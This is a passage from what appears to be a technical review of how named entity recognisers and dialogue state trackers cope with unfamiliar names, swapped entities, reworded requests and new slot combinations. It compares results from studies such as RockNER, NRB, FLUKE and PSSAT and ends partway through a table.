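On CoNLL-2003, the oracle with separate models for the text before and after the word scored 75.3, while the BiLSTM-CRF that combines both sides scored 59.8. The oracle was also right on 22 of the 47 words that people had identified and the BiLSTM-CRF had not. The researchers conclude that a model given all the information at once does not combine it in the best way.

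However, an oracle chooses knowing the right answer, which a real system cannot do, so the oracle will gain from almost any second model. If two models guess at random between two labels, each is right half of the time, but an oracle choosing between them is right 75% of the time. The oracle's score is also inflated because context-only BERT marked many ordinary words as names, and the oracle discards these false alarms whenever the other model did not mark the word. That probably explains much of the jump to 83.7 from the models' individual scores of 59.8 and 51.6.

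Comparing the oracle with full BERT is more informative. On MUC-6 the full model scored 96.7, higher than an oracle choosing between its word-only and context-only versions, so it must have combined word and context to label some words that neither version got right. On WikiGold the same oracle beat the full model by almost 12 points. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that BERT's attention to the word keeps it from using helpful context. This is plausible where names are less familiar, but some of the 12 points must come from the oracle knowing the correct labels when it chooses. Entity-switched test sets, which put a different name into the same sentence, check more directly what a complete model relies on.

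### A similar test on large language models

Large language models seem to need less of the sentence to find names than the BiLSTM experiments might suggest. *ToMMeR* (2025) trains a small detector on the internal vectors of language models such as Llama-3.2-1B. These models process text from left to right, so their vector for a word contains no information about later words. The detector still came close to the best published results on several datasets when it was part of a complete NER system, and the information it needed was already in the early layers. On those datasets, the words after a name evidently add little once a model has the name and the words before it. The experiment does not separate the contribution of the name from that of the preceding words.

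## Test sets with replaced or misleading names

Another way to find out what a trained model relies on is to change the names in its test sentences without changing the model. The context stays the same, so any drop in the score is due to the new names.

A lower score on a test set with replaced names does not show why the new names are harder for the model. The model may have memorised the old names in training, but the new names may also have unusual forms, be rare in pretraining text or make their sentences implausible.

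### Names from different countries

In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name, scored the models, and repeated this with other names. They made 20 names for each of the 15 most populous countries by pairing common first names with random family names. China has two sets, one from the mainland and one from Taiwan. The United States also has two sets. One contains common names, and the other, labelled "difficult", contains Native American names, African American names, and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. Full names replaced full names and surnames replaced surnames, so each text stayed coherent.

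These are the average percentages of name words that three models found:

| Names in the test set | BiLSTM-CRF, word vectors | BiLSTM-CRF, word vectors and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| US, common | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| India | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Ethiopia | 96.8 | 98.6 | 90.6 |
| Nigeria | 92.2 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| US, difficult | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Indonesia | 84.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
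| Vietnam | 78.2 | 78.5 | 84.2 |

Precision never fell by more than 2.3 points. With American, Russian, Indian and Mexican names, all three models found more of the names than they had in the original text. Memory of training names can explain little of this pattern. By Tu and Lignos's count, about 85% of the people in the original test set did not appear in the training data, so the swap removed few memorised names. The differences between countries depend more on whether a name looks like a person's name to the model.

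F1 varied far more between individual names than between countries. The BiLSTM-CRF without character-level input scored 98.8 with "Jose Mari Andrada", 37.8 with "Trinity Washington" and 37.9 with "My On", a Vietnamese name made up of two common English words. Because each country had only 20 names, removing "My On" would raise the Vietnamese average from 84.2 to 86.6. The version of BERT in the study ignores capital letters, so it received "My On" as "my on".

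Agarwal and colleagues then replaced people, places and organisations together. They sorted the organisations by hand into groups such as banks, newspapers and sports teams, so that a newspaper, for example, would not replace a bank. With Indian names, F1 across all entity types fell from 91.2 to 80.7 for the BiLSTM-CRF without character-level input and from 94.4 to 91.5 for BERT. With Vietnamese names, it fell to 73.6 for the BiLSTM-CRF and 88.2 for BERT. Replacing only people's names with Indian ones had caused no loss, so places and organisations probably caused most of the drop in the Indian version.

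Some of the errors occurred where the surrounding words narrowed down the entity type. The BiLSTM-CRF labelled both Tien Phong in "the Italian newspaper Tien Phong" and Ha Long Bay in "Bottom team Ha Long Bay" as people. The replacements made other sentences implausible. In one, the Indian city of Dhanbad replaces Japan as the defending champion of football's Asian Cup, which might conflict with what a model had learned about football.

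The results matter for fairness whatever their cause. In the same sentences, BERT missed 15.8% of the words in Vietnamese names and 0.3% of those in common American names. A program that used it to remove names from documents would expose people with Vietnamese names far more often than people with common American names. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to photographic methods optimised for white skin. But nationality accounts for only part of the difference, since BERT's recall was also 11 points lower on the difficult American names than on the common ones.

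### Generated names in OntoNotes

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, ran a similar test on OntoNotes with the ready-made taggers of three popular software libraries. Stanza's is a BiLSTM-CRF, spaCy's is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and SparkNLP's is a BiLSTM-CRF with BERT vectors. Most of the new names came from Faker, a program that generates fake personal data for a chosen country. These are the F1 scores for people:

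| Names in the test set | Stanza | spaCy | SparkNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| Everyone called "Dodo" | 93.0 | 91.5 | 83.0 |
| American | 88.2 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Indian | 90.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Indian, women's names only | 90.2 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Thai, women's names only | 80.8 | 83.6 | 80.6 |

Replacing names with Thai ones lowered F1 on person names by 10 to 13 points but overall F1 by only 2 to 3, because OntoNotes has 17 other entity types. Overall F1 can therefore hide a serious weakness on one type.

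Stanza did almost as well when every person's name was replaced with "Dodo", so it does not need a familiar name to recognise a person. SparkNLP's score fell by 10 points with the same change. However, the range of results from "Jose Mari Andrada" to "My On" showed that the result for one name does not reliably predict the result for others.

The two Indian versions help address a common objection to swapped names, that they may not agree with the rest of the text. In the version with women's names, men also received them, so "he" could refer to someone called Samaira. Each model's scores on the two versions differed by less than a point, so mismatched pronouns seem to have had little effect on these taggers.

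F1 fell much more for places, from about 95 to between 68 and 73, when Irish place names replaced all countries, cities and states. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that the models had memorised place names, since 75.7% of the words in the original test places also occur in the training data, compared with 61.2% for people. This is plausible, but the replacements were also less natural, because a sentence about a country's army could end up being about an Irish town. For places with several words, the program added suffixes to a generated place name, so some of the resulting names probably do not belong to real places.

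They also retrained the models on ten random splits of OntoNotes. The overall F1 varied by 0.8 points for SparkNLP, 1.3 for Stanza and 4.2 for spaCy. This variation cannot explain the losses from new names, because the same trained model labelled the same sentences before and after the names were swapped. When they trained the models only on news, F1 was between 83 and 89 on news but 52 to 67 on telephone conversations. This drop in overall F1 was larger than any caused by the name swaps, though conversations differ from news in their names as well as their wording.

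### Unfamiliar from training or from pretraining

Replacement names are often rare in both the tagged training data and the pretraining text, so a lower score does not show which kind of rarity matters.

The results for Ethiopian names suggest that pretraining, or the way a model represents words, matters a good deal. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, BERT found 90.6% of the words in Ethiopian names, while the BiLSTM-CRF with character-level input found 98.6%. BERT was also the weakest of the study's three models on Nigerian and Filipino names. All three learned from the same tagged sentences, so memory of those sentences cannot easily explain why BERT did worse on these names despite being the better model overall.

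A cleaner test of memorisation would use pairs of names that are equally common in pretraining text and similar in form, with only one of each pair in the tagged training data. If a model did better on the names from the training data in the same sentences, it would almost certainly have memorised them. The swaps by Agarwal and colleagues and by Vajjala and Balasubramaniam do not include such pairs. They are a useful measure of how well a model handles new names, but weak evidence of what it stored in training.

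### New names compared with new contexts

*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) changed both the names and the contexts in OntoNotes to create OntoRock.

A program first linked each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The name was then replaced with another member of the same Wikidata class. Beijing is in the class "big city", for example, so Bari could replace it. Replacement names for people were random combinations of first, middle and last names. This method is more careful than replacing every country and city with an Irish place name. It produced 279,290 possible replacements from 1,090 classes.

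To change the context, they hid up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and had BERT suggest words for the gaps. They used suggestions ranked between 100th and 200th, which should fit the grammar but be less predictable than the top ones. These are the F1 scores of six systems:

| Model | Original | New names | New context words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
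| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Replacing the names lowered the systems' scores by 29 to 44 points, while replacing context words lowered them by only 5 to 7. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models tend to memorise name patterns and do not use the context properly.

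However, the researchers changed the names much more than the context. In a test set of 153,000 words, they replaced 93% of the names but only about two context words per sentence. If the loss is roughly proportional to the number of names replaced, replacing a fifth of them would lower RoBERTa-CRF's score by about 6 points, close to the 5 points it lost from the context changes. The context changes may also have left the most informative phrases intact.

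Lin and colleagues also selected names more strictly than contexts, keeping only names that the tested models labelled wrongly when the name was the whole sentence. They chose the new contexts because these lowered the score of the BiLSTM-CRF, the weakest of the six systems, so the contexts may have been difficult mainly for that model.

Their conclusion also holds only if the context is enough to identify the name, and often it isn't. The error that increased most was RoBERTa-CRF labelling natural places, such as mountain ranges, as countries, cities or states. Many sentences about travelling somewhere would fit either type. In another example, "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State" replaces "New Year" before the word "holiday". "Holiday" indicates that an event comes before it, but not where the long name begins.

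The combined test provides some better evidence. If a model relies more on context when names are unfamiliar, changing the context should lower its score more with new names than with the original ones. But changing the context words lowered RoBERTa-CRF's score by 5.2 points with the original names and 4.9 with the new ones. This suggests that the model did not rely much more on those words when the names were unfamiliar, though the context changes may have been too mild to reveal a difference.

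Lin and colleagues also report that the two changes caused errors on different names, with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.04. Based on RoBERTa-CRF's recall, random errors would overlap by about 0.11, and names that are difficult in every version should raise the overlap further. The reported overlap may therefore be low partly because names are hard to match between two differently worded versions.

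### Sentences in which the name is misleading

Ghaddar and colleagues' test set, NRB (short for name regularity bias), consists of 5,275 real sentences from Wikipedia, like the earlier one about Obama in Fukui Prefecture. Another is "Gonzales is a small city in Ascension Parish, Louisiana", where a name that looks like a surname refers to a place.

The researchers started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. The page for "Bromwich" lists the city of West Bromwich, a football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich. Freebase, a database of facts, provided the type of each article's subject, and they assumed that the name had that type throughout the article.

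Two taggers then selected the sentences. Stanford's had to give the name a wrong type with a confidence above 0.85. The second used only the context. To build it, the researchers replaced the names in Wikipedia with their types and trained a simple language model on sequences of up to five words. The model then estimated how well each type fitted the gap left by a name. In "___ is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", it gave 0.61 to places, 0.28 to organisations and 0.11 to people. The correct type had to lead by at least 0.25 for a sentence to qualify. A person checked the results and removed only 1.3%.

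The 5,192 control sentences use the same names, but both taggers labelled them correctly. These are the F1 scores of models trained on CoNLL-2003:

| Model | CoNLL-2003 test set | Misleading names | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF, Flair vectors | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, ELMo vectors | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
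| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The five models score within 1.1 points of each other on the ordinary test set, where the Flair model is the best, but on misleading names Flair is 48 points behind BERT-large. Every model gets the boundaries of the names right more than 99% of the time, so failure to find the names does not explain the gap.

Training on OntoNotes, which is four times larger, gave BERT almost the same score on misleading names (75.4 for BERT-large). Ghaddar and colleagues attribute BERT's advantage to its pretraining, in which it learns to predict hidden words. When they fine-tuned BERT with random weights in every layer above the word vectors, its score fell to about the level of the BiLSTMs. But some of the advantage may come from BERT having seen Wikipedia's phrasing, or even the test sentences, during pretraining.

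The researchers chose control sentences in which the context hardly favoured one type over another (a gap of less than 0.1), so a model could label them correctly from the name alone. High scores on these controls show that a model can recognise names in Wikipedia prose, but not that a model trained on news can interpret Wikipedia contexts. The models clearly relied on the name in the misleading sentences, but the controls leave open the possibility that some did so because they had never learned what "a small city in Ascension Parish" implies about the name before it.

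The scores also don't indicate error rates for ordinary text, because the test set contains only sentences that Stanford's tagger got wrong. Changes to the training method raised BERT-large's score to almost 90, so most of the sentences evidently contain enough information to label the name correctly.

Another experiment by Ghaddar and colleagues shows how much the choice of sentences affects scores. They shuffled the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set without regard to type, so that a place could appear where a person had been. BERT-large scored 25.5, compared with 75.6 on the natural sentences with misleading names. In many of the shuffled sentences, such as "James won the league", the context alone does not show which type of name belongs there.

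The researchers also translated the test into seven languages, discarding sentences that changed too much when translated back into English. Fine-tuned BERT models scored from 54.3 (Afrikaans) to 72.3 (Spanish), compared with 86 to 96 on the controls. The problem therefore also occurs in other languages, although automatic translation could have weakened some contextual clues.

### Recent tests on large language models

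Large language models also respond strongly to changes of name. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made 17 kinds of small changes to Wikipedia sentences, with about 100 examples of each. One kind of change replaced names and places with ones from regions that are probably rare in training text, such as Central Asia and Oceania. GPT-4o wrote the changed sentences, and human annotators checked them and labelled their names.

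For each sentence i, let o<sub>i</sub> be the model's F1 on the original and m<sub>i</sub> its F1 on the altered version, both between 0 and 1. The score for instability is

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|$$

where N is the number of sentences. New names and places gave an average of 25.8 across eight models, more than twice as much as any other change. The figures were similar for BERT (25.1), GPT-5 (22.0) and DeepSeek R1 (27.8).

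But the formula counts improvements as well as losses. Otmakhova and colleagues found that the new names were usually easier for the models to recognise, as American and Indian names were in CoNLL-2003. The result therefore shows that the models are sensitive to names, but not that they do worse on names from these regions. The new labels, on which annotators often disagreed, may also explain some of the change. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because adding a word with "and" or "or" also required new labels and gave a score of only 9.3.

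Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested whether language models mistake real people's names for other things. They collected about 12,000 names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Adomite, for example, is a real surname that resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into five short texts that could be about either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. For comparison, they used 200 common American first names. The table gives recall for five of the 14 systems:

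| System | Common first names | All unusual names | Like organisations | Like minerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 59% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 67% | 10% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 83% | 83% | 41% |

Flair, a much older and smaller tagger, did better than GPT-5 on the unusual names. The models often labelled a name as the type of thing it resembled, or left it out. Mentioning the problem in the prompt and adding one example raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall from 78% to 95%. This suggests that it could recognise many of these names as people's but did not do so by default.

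Pham and colleagues deliberately wrote texts that leave the type of a name open, so a model that labels Adomite as a mineral is not necessarily ignoring the context. This differs from labelling Gonzales as a person when the sentence shows it is a city. People made similar mistakes to the models. In a survey, 204 respondents identified 66% of a selection of difficult names as people, but only 33% of those that resembled minerals. The errors still matter for privacy software, because a name that a model misses will remain in the text.

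Newer models do much better, with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash finding 92% to 93% of the unusual names. But every name in the benchmark belongs to a person, so a model would get a perfect score by labelling every unfamiliar capitalised word as a person. Putting the names of real minerals and organisations in the same texts would show whether the newer models can distinguish them from people or are only more likely to answer "person".

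## Dialogue systems facing new slot values and new phrasings

Dialogue state tracking extends slot filling to conversations with several turns. After each turn, the model updates a list of slots and their values. If a user asks a booking assistant for a train to Ely and later adds "on Monday, please", the list should contain both train destination = Ely and train day = Monday, so that the assistant can search for the right trains.

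Many of these models, called trackers, write out the values as text instead of tagging words in the request. This makes memorised values easier to spot, because a tracker that generates text can output "Cambridge" when nobody has mentioned it, while a sequence labeller can only mark words that are in the text.

The standard measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns after which the whole list is right:

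$$\text{JGA}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_t=S_t]$$

Here T is the number of turns, S<sub>t</sub> is the correct list after turn t, and Ŝ<sub>t</sub> is the tracker's list. A turn counts as 1 if every slot matches, including the slots that should be empty, and as 0 otherwise. If the tracker doesn't correct a wrong slot, the later turns count as 0 too. If a system has 30 slots and gets each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, its joint goal accuracy is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%.

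Most of the experiments use MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 typed dialogues about trains, hotels, restaurants and other services around Cambridge in England. One crowd worker played a user with an assigned goal, and another played the system. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *RADDLE*, point out that workers who follow template instructions mostly write straightforward requests, without the variations and errors of real conversation. The same values also recur. *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) counts 37 hotel names in MultiWOZ, 35 of which occur in the training data. If "a train to" is nearly always followed by one of a dozen cities, a model can do well in training by memorising the cities, without learning to copy an unfamiliar one.

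Some older test sets could not reveal whether a system fails on new slot values. *An End-to-end Approach for Handling Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking* (2018) notes that every value in the test data of DSTC2, a collection of restaurant searches, also occurs in training. The researchers therefore chose 26 of the 74 food types and removed the training examples that had them as the answer. Because the test sentences are unchanged, this method avoids the implausible sentences that replacement names can produce.

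### Unseen values in MultiWOZ

Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that "cambridge" fills about half of the train destinations, although there are 13 possible cities. One of their measures of this imbalance is the normalised min-entropy,

$$\log_R\frac{1}{r_{\max}}$$

where R is the number of possible values and r<sub>max</sub> is the share of the most common one. It is 1 if all values are equally common and 0 if one value accounts for every case. For train destinations it is about 0.27, while for the days of train, hotel and restaurant bookings it is about 0.95.

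The imbalance can affect a tracker's output even in an ordinary dialogue. In one of their examples, the user tells the system only which day the train should leave. SimpleTOD, a tracker based on the language model GPT-2, correctly added Wednesday but also set the destination to Cambridge, which nobody had mentioned.

To test for memorised values, Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test set with names that came from another collection of dialogues and did not occur in the MultiWOZ training data. The joint goal accuracy of DST-BART, a fine-tuned version of the language model BART, fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. They report this test for DST-BART only.

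In one altered dialogue, the system offered "hotel kings cross", a replacement name, and the user accepted. DST-BART recorded the hotel as "a and b guest house", a name that does not occur in the conversation. The user then asked about "cinelux almaden cinema", another replacement name, and DST-BART copied it correctly. DST-BART may have had more trouble with new names when the system introduced them and the user only agreed.

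Qian and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised names, but they give examples rather than a count of such errors. Joint goal accuracy also makes the problem look larger than it is for individual slots. If every list contained one replaced name and the tracker got half of those names wrong, its score would halve even if it handled the other slots as well as before.

Qian and colleagues also found that annotators often disagreed about whether to record a name that the system suggested. Correcting such inconsistencies raised DST-BART's score from 56.0% to 67.4% on a later version of MultiWOZ, so some of the apparent errors on the ordinary test set were labelling mistakes. These mistakes cannot easily explain the drop, because changing the names does not change which slots the annotators filled in.

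Soltau, Shafran and colleagues at Google (2022) found similar losses in other trackers when they prepared a spoken version of MultiWOZ for *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*. They first changed a few values in the input to an existing tracker. The tracker gave the destination as Cambridge for "i want to go to new york" and as Ely for "i want to go to dublin". It also output 17:43 for 17:41 and 19:00 for 19:12.

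These answers are strong evidence that the tracker used stored values, since the correct values were in the request. Soltau and colleagues conclude that the tracker ignored the new values, but it gave different answers to the two requests for a city, which differ only in the city named. Unless earlier turns of the dialogues differed, the tracker must have used the new name in some way, perhaps by matching it to a city from its training data.

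They then replaced the values throughout the test dialogues with American cities, hotels and restaurants, and shifted the times. The last column shows the scores after training on about 100 times as much data, made by putting different values into the original training dialogues. Those values came from separate lists from the ones used for the test.

| Tracker | Original values | New values | New values, after varied training |
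|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence T5 | 55.4% | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| D3ST, base | 54.2% | 22.0% | 41.6% |
| D3ST, large | 54.5% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| D3ST, XXL | 57.8% | 43.1% | 52.8% |

D3ST is also based on T5, but its input includes a short description of each slot. The four trackers score within 4 points of each other on the original values, but on the new values the largest tracker, with 11 billion parameters, scores 18 points higher than the next best.

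Training with varied values recovered between 60% and 66% of each loss. The narrow range of training values therefore caused most of the drop, and the altered dialogues contained enough information for these models to do much better. Part of the recovery may have come from learning what American names look like rather than from using context better.

### Two causes of the same drop

A tracker that copies values from the conversation can lose just as much accuracy without inventing any values. Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2022) tested one such tracker, TripPy-R, in *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data*. For every slot, a component called the slot gate determines whether the current turn provides a value and, if so, where it comes from: the user's words, the system's last message, another slot (as when a taxi should go to the restaurant just booked) or a fixed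 answer such as "yes". The tracker copies the value only after this step.

They used two test sets with new values. Their own replaces 84% of the values with invented but sensible ones, and always replaces a given value with the same substitute. The other is the one by Qian and colleagues, which replaces only names but mixes up their kinds, so that a restaurant can become a train stop. These are the joint goal accuracies:

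| Tracker | Ordinary test set | Invented values | Names from Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DST-BART | 56.0% | – | 27.0% |
| TripPy, an earlier version | 55.3% | 40.1% | 29.2% |
| TripPy-R | 56.0% | 42.2% | 29.7% |

On the mixed-up names, TripPy-R lost 26 points, almost as many as DST-BART. Heck and colleagues traced the loss mainly to the slot gate. Its performance fell by 23.3% for slots about trains but only 6.4% for the others, probably because most of the substitutes don't look like train stops. The drop was smaller for taxi slots, since a taxi can go to almost any kind of place. The size of the loss did not depend mainly on the number of new values, since TripPy-R lost only 14 points on the set that replaced 84% of the values.

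Suppose a user asks for a train to Dublin on Monday. One tracker sets the destination to Cambridge, and the other leaves it empty because its gate did not respond to Dublin. Joint goal accuracy counts both turns as wrong. For a slot that should have a value, the chance of getting it right is

$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{slot noticed})\times P(\text{right value}\mid\text{slot noticed})$$

Two trackers can both score 50% on a slot when only one of them is repeating values from memory. That one detects every mention of the slot but fills in the wrong value half the time (1 × 0.5), while the other detects half of the mentions and copies each value correctly (0.5 × 1).

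Reporting the two factors separately would show which of them has changed. *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (2023) does something close to this for spoken MultiWOZ with replaced values. It measures both whether a tracker chose the right slots and how often the values it filled in were right. For trackers that generate text, researchers could also count the wrong answers that occur in the training data but not in the dialogue.

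A slot gate can still fail because it relies too much on names. In "a train to X", the context shows that X is the destination, so the gate should respond whatever X is. When Heck and colleagues hid the values in the system's messages from TripPy-R, its accuracy on the mixed-up names rose from 29.7% to 36.0%, which suggests that the names had caused some of the gate's errors. They saw a similar error in a small collection of film bookings, where trackers regularly recorded the film title "last christmas" as a date. A tracker can make either error just by learning what a slot's values usually look like, without remembering any particular training value.

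*RADDLE* has another test in which the overall score is misleading. Peng and colleagues trained trackers on 50 dialogues about reminders and tested them on dialogues with new values. GPT-2 scored 28.3%, and SOLOIST, a version of GPT-2 with further pretraining on dialogues, scored 69.1%. They say that simple string matching could get almost everything right, so the information was in the text. But GPT-2 could handle new names and times to some extent, and its score was low mainly because it failed to track the day. There are few ways to name a day, so unfamiliar names probably don't explain most of its errors.

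### The same request in other words

Rewording a request while keeping its values can test for memorised context patterns. Peng and colleagues had crowd workers write four new versions of user turns from MultiWOZ, repeating the slot values exactly: a paraphrase, a longer version, a shorter version and one with typing errors. For a fifth version, the researchers converted the requests to speech, added noise and transcribed the result with a speech recogniser, at a word error rate of about 30%.

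SOLOIST's joint goal accuracy fell from 53.2% on the original requests to 40.3% on paraphrases, 38.2% on longer versions and 37.2% on shorter ones. New slot values can explain little of this drop. However, SOLOIST was trained on only 50 dialogues for each domain, such as hotels or trains, so its training data contained few ways of making any request.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PSSAT*, trained on far more data, 61,117 requests, and used all of these rewritten versions except the one with typing errors. They start from the claim, for which they cite RockNER among others, that slot-filling models memorise both slot values and the contexts around them. Their remedy is to add training requests with more varied wording:

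1. They train BART to restore hidden parts of tweets, because tweets contain more varied language than the dialogues. One version of the task hides random words. The other keeps a tweet's keywords and hides parts of the text around them.
2. The resulting models rewrite the training requests. They keep the slot values and replace some of the other words, and the new words get the tag O.
3. A tagger labels the rewritten requests, and the researchers discard those where its tags differ from the expected ones.
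4. A BiLSTM tagger trains on the original and rewritten requests together.

Here are the F1 scores of the BiLSTM with this training and with three alternatives:

| Training | Original requests | Speech errors | Paraphrased | Longer | Shorter | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| With random words deleted | 95.9 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 85.7 |
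| PSSAT without the tweets | 95.9 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| PSSAT | 96.2 | 84.6 | 90.1 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

PSSAT recovered about a quarter of the performance the tagger lost when the wording changed. Deleting random words, a much simpler method, recovered about half as much as PSSAT. The average rose less, from 86.3 to about 88.1, when the BiLSTM took BERT vectors as input.

PSSAT's advantage over random deletion may not be reliable. In *NOISE-BERT*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024) reran PSSAT with the original code, and it averaged 85.7 on the same four kinds of request, matching random deletion's average in the original study. Their own method, which includes training BERT to guess hidden slot values from the rest of the request, averaged 87.2. This training could improve BERT's use of context, but it could also teach BERT that trains usually go to Cambridge. The study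 has no test with unseen values that would show which happened.

### Did PSSAT reduce memorising?

Dong and colleagues conclude that PSSAT reduces the memorising of both values and contexts. Their evidence is a sample of 500 outputs in which they sorted the errors by hand:

| Type of error | Ordinary training | PSSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Entity mention | 23 (38.3%) | 19 (39.6%) |
| Changed context | 16 (26.7%) | 11 (22.9%) |
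| Entity location | 12 (20.0%) | 9 (18.8%) |
| Other | 9 (15.0%) | 9 (18.8%) |
| All | 60 | 48 |

The PSSAT paper associates entity-mention errors with memorised values. With PSSAT, these errors fell from 23 to 19. That is a drop of 17%, compared with 20% for all errors and 31% for errors caused by changed context, so their share of all errors rose slightly. If PSSAT had specifically reduced the memorising of values, entity-mention errors should have fallen faster than the rest. A difference of four errors could also easily be due to chance.

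The categories don't show what caused an error either. A mistake on a value could come from memorisation, an unusual spelling or an unclear request. The researchers did not check whether the values occurred in the training data, or whether the tagger had given them a label they had in training.

One of the PSSAT paper's examples is better explained by a memorised context. The tagger with ordinary training labelled "4" correctly in "i need a booking for 4 people", but called it a time in "i need seats for 4". The number is the same in both, so the tagger had probably relied on the word "people", though the shorter request is also more ambiguous. PSSAT corrected the error, as one would expect from varied wording.

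PSSAT seems unlikely to stop a model from memorising values, because its rewritten requests repeat the original values in more contexts. According to the gradient argument, a value that recurs in many contexts is the easier cue to learn. *RADDLE*'s separate test with unseen values would have been a better check, but Dong and colleagues did not use it.

### New combinations of slots

A model may also memorise which slots occur together. Ray, Shen and Jin (2023), in *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding*, tested this with a BERT tagger on ATIS, the collection of flight requests, and SNIPS, which covers topics such as music, weather and restaurants. For instance, a model that has learned from "show flights to boston" and "find flights from atlanta" should be able to label "show flights from atlanta to boston".

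In their first test, no combination of slots in the test requests occurs in the training data. In the second, the training requests have at most two slots each, while most test requests have more. In both tests, they replaced any unseen value with a value of the same type from the training data, so a drop in the score cannot come from unfamiliar values.

With new slot combinations, F1 was about 1 point lower on ATIS and 3 points lower on SNIPS than that of a BERT tagger trained on the full training set. In the test with more slots, it was about 7 points lower on ATIS and 5 points lower on SNIPS. Ray and colleagues conclude that the tagger had learned misleading associations between slots.

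However, the tagger in the comparison had much more training data. For new combinations on SNIPS, the reduced training set had 1,939 requests instead of 13,784. Training on a random sample of the same size would have shown how much of the loss came from having less data. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the whole loss, since the test with more slots left 7,107 training requests on SNIPS and still produced a larger loss than the test with new combinations.

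The number of slots does not seem to be the main difficulty, since scores did not fall steadily as it rose. On ATIS, the tagger scored 76.0 on test requests with two slots, 89.4 with three and 95.8 with six. On SNIPS, its score stayed between 91 and 94 for requests with three to six slots. The two-slot requests in the ATIS test set were no longer than those in training, but their slot combinations were new.

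A change in training supports the idea that the tagger had learned too much about which slots go together. Ray and colleagues made extra training examples by joining two requests that had the same purpose but different slots, with a full stop between them. These examples, together with an added penalty on the model's attention, raised F1 in the test with more slots by about 5 points on ATIS and 4 on SNIPS. Most of the gain came from the joined requests, which add new combinations of slots but no new values or wording.

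Their other evidence is weaker. When the tagger processed "rock" in "play rock from the eighties", it gave more attention to "eighties" than to "play", which they see as a possible sign of a misleading association. But "from the eighties" is a good clue that "rock" means the music, so a person might use it too.

### Language models and speech

Memorised values can hide speech recognition errors, because a tracker that has memorised "Cambridge" can output it even when the transcript gets the word wrong. With the original MultiWOZ values, a T5 tracker in the study by Soltau and colleagues scored 58.1% on written requests and 47.2% on transcribed speech. Training on transcripts raised the latter to 56.0%. With new values, the largest tracker scored 52.8% on written requests and 32.1% on transcripts of synthetic speech, and training on transcripts raised the latter only to 38.4%. These results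 come from different trackers, but any tracker has the wrong city name to copy when the recogniser turns "moxee" into "marcy".

Recent speech models skip the transcript and pass a representation of the sound to a language model. *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint goal accuracy of 42.17% on SpokenWOZ, a collection of spoken dialogues, using the language model Gemma-2-9B. Correcting the output by approximate matching greatly improved the results for names. Names were therefore a weak point, but the errors may come from misrecognised speech rather than from substituting names seen in training. The overall score also does not separate slot values seen in training from unseen ones.

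Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, tested unseen slot types, which is a different problem. A model trained to find departure cities might have to find stopover cities, and the cities themselves could be familiar. They fine-tuned models on scripted call-centre conversations and tested them on real calls, separating slot types that occurred in training from those that did not. These are the F1 scores, which give credit for partial matches:

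| System | Seen slot types | Unseen slot types |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, written transcripts | 89.1 | 66.3 |
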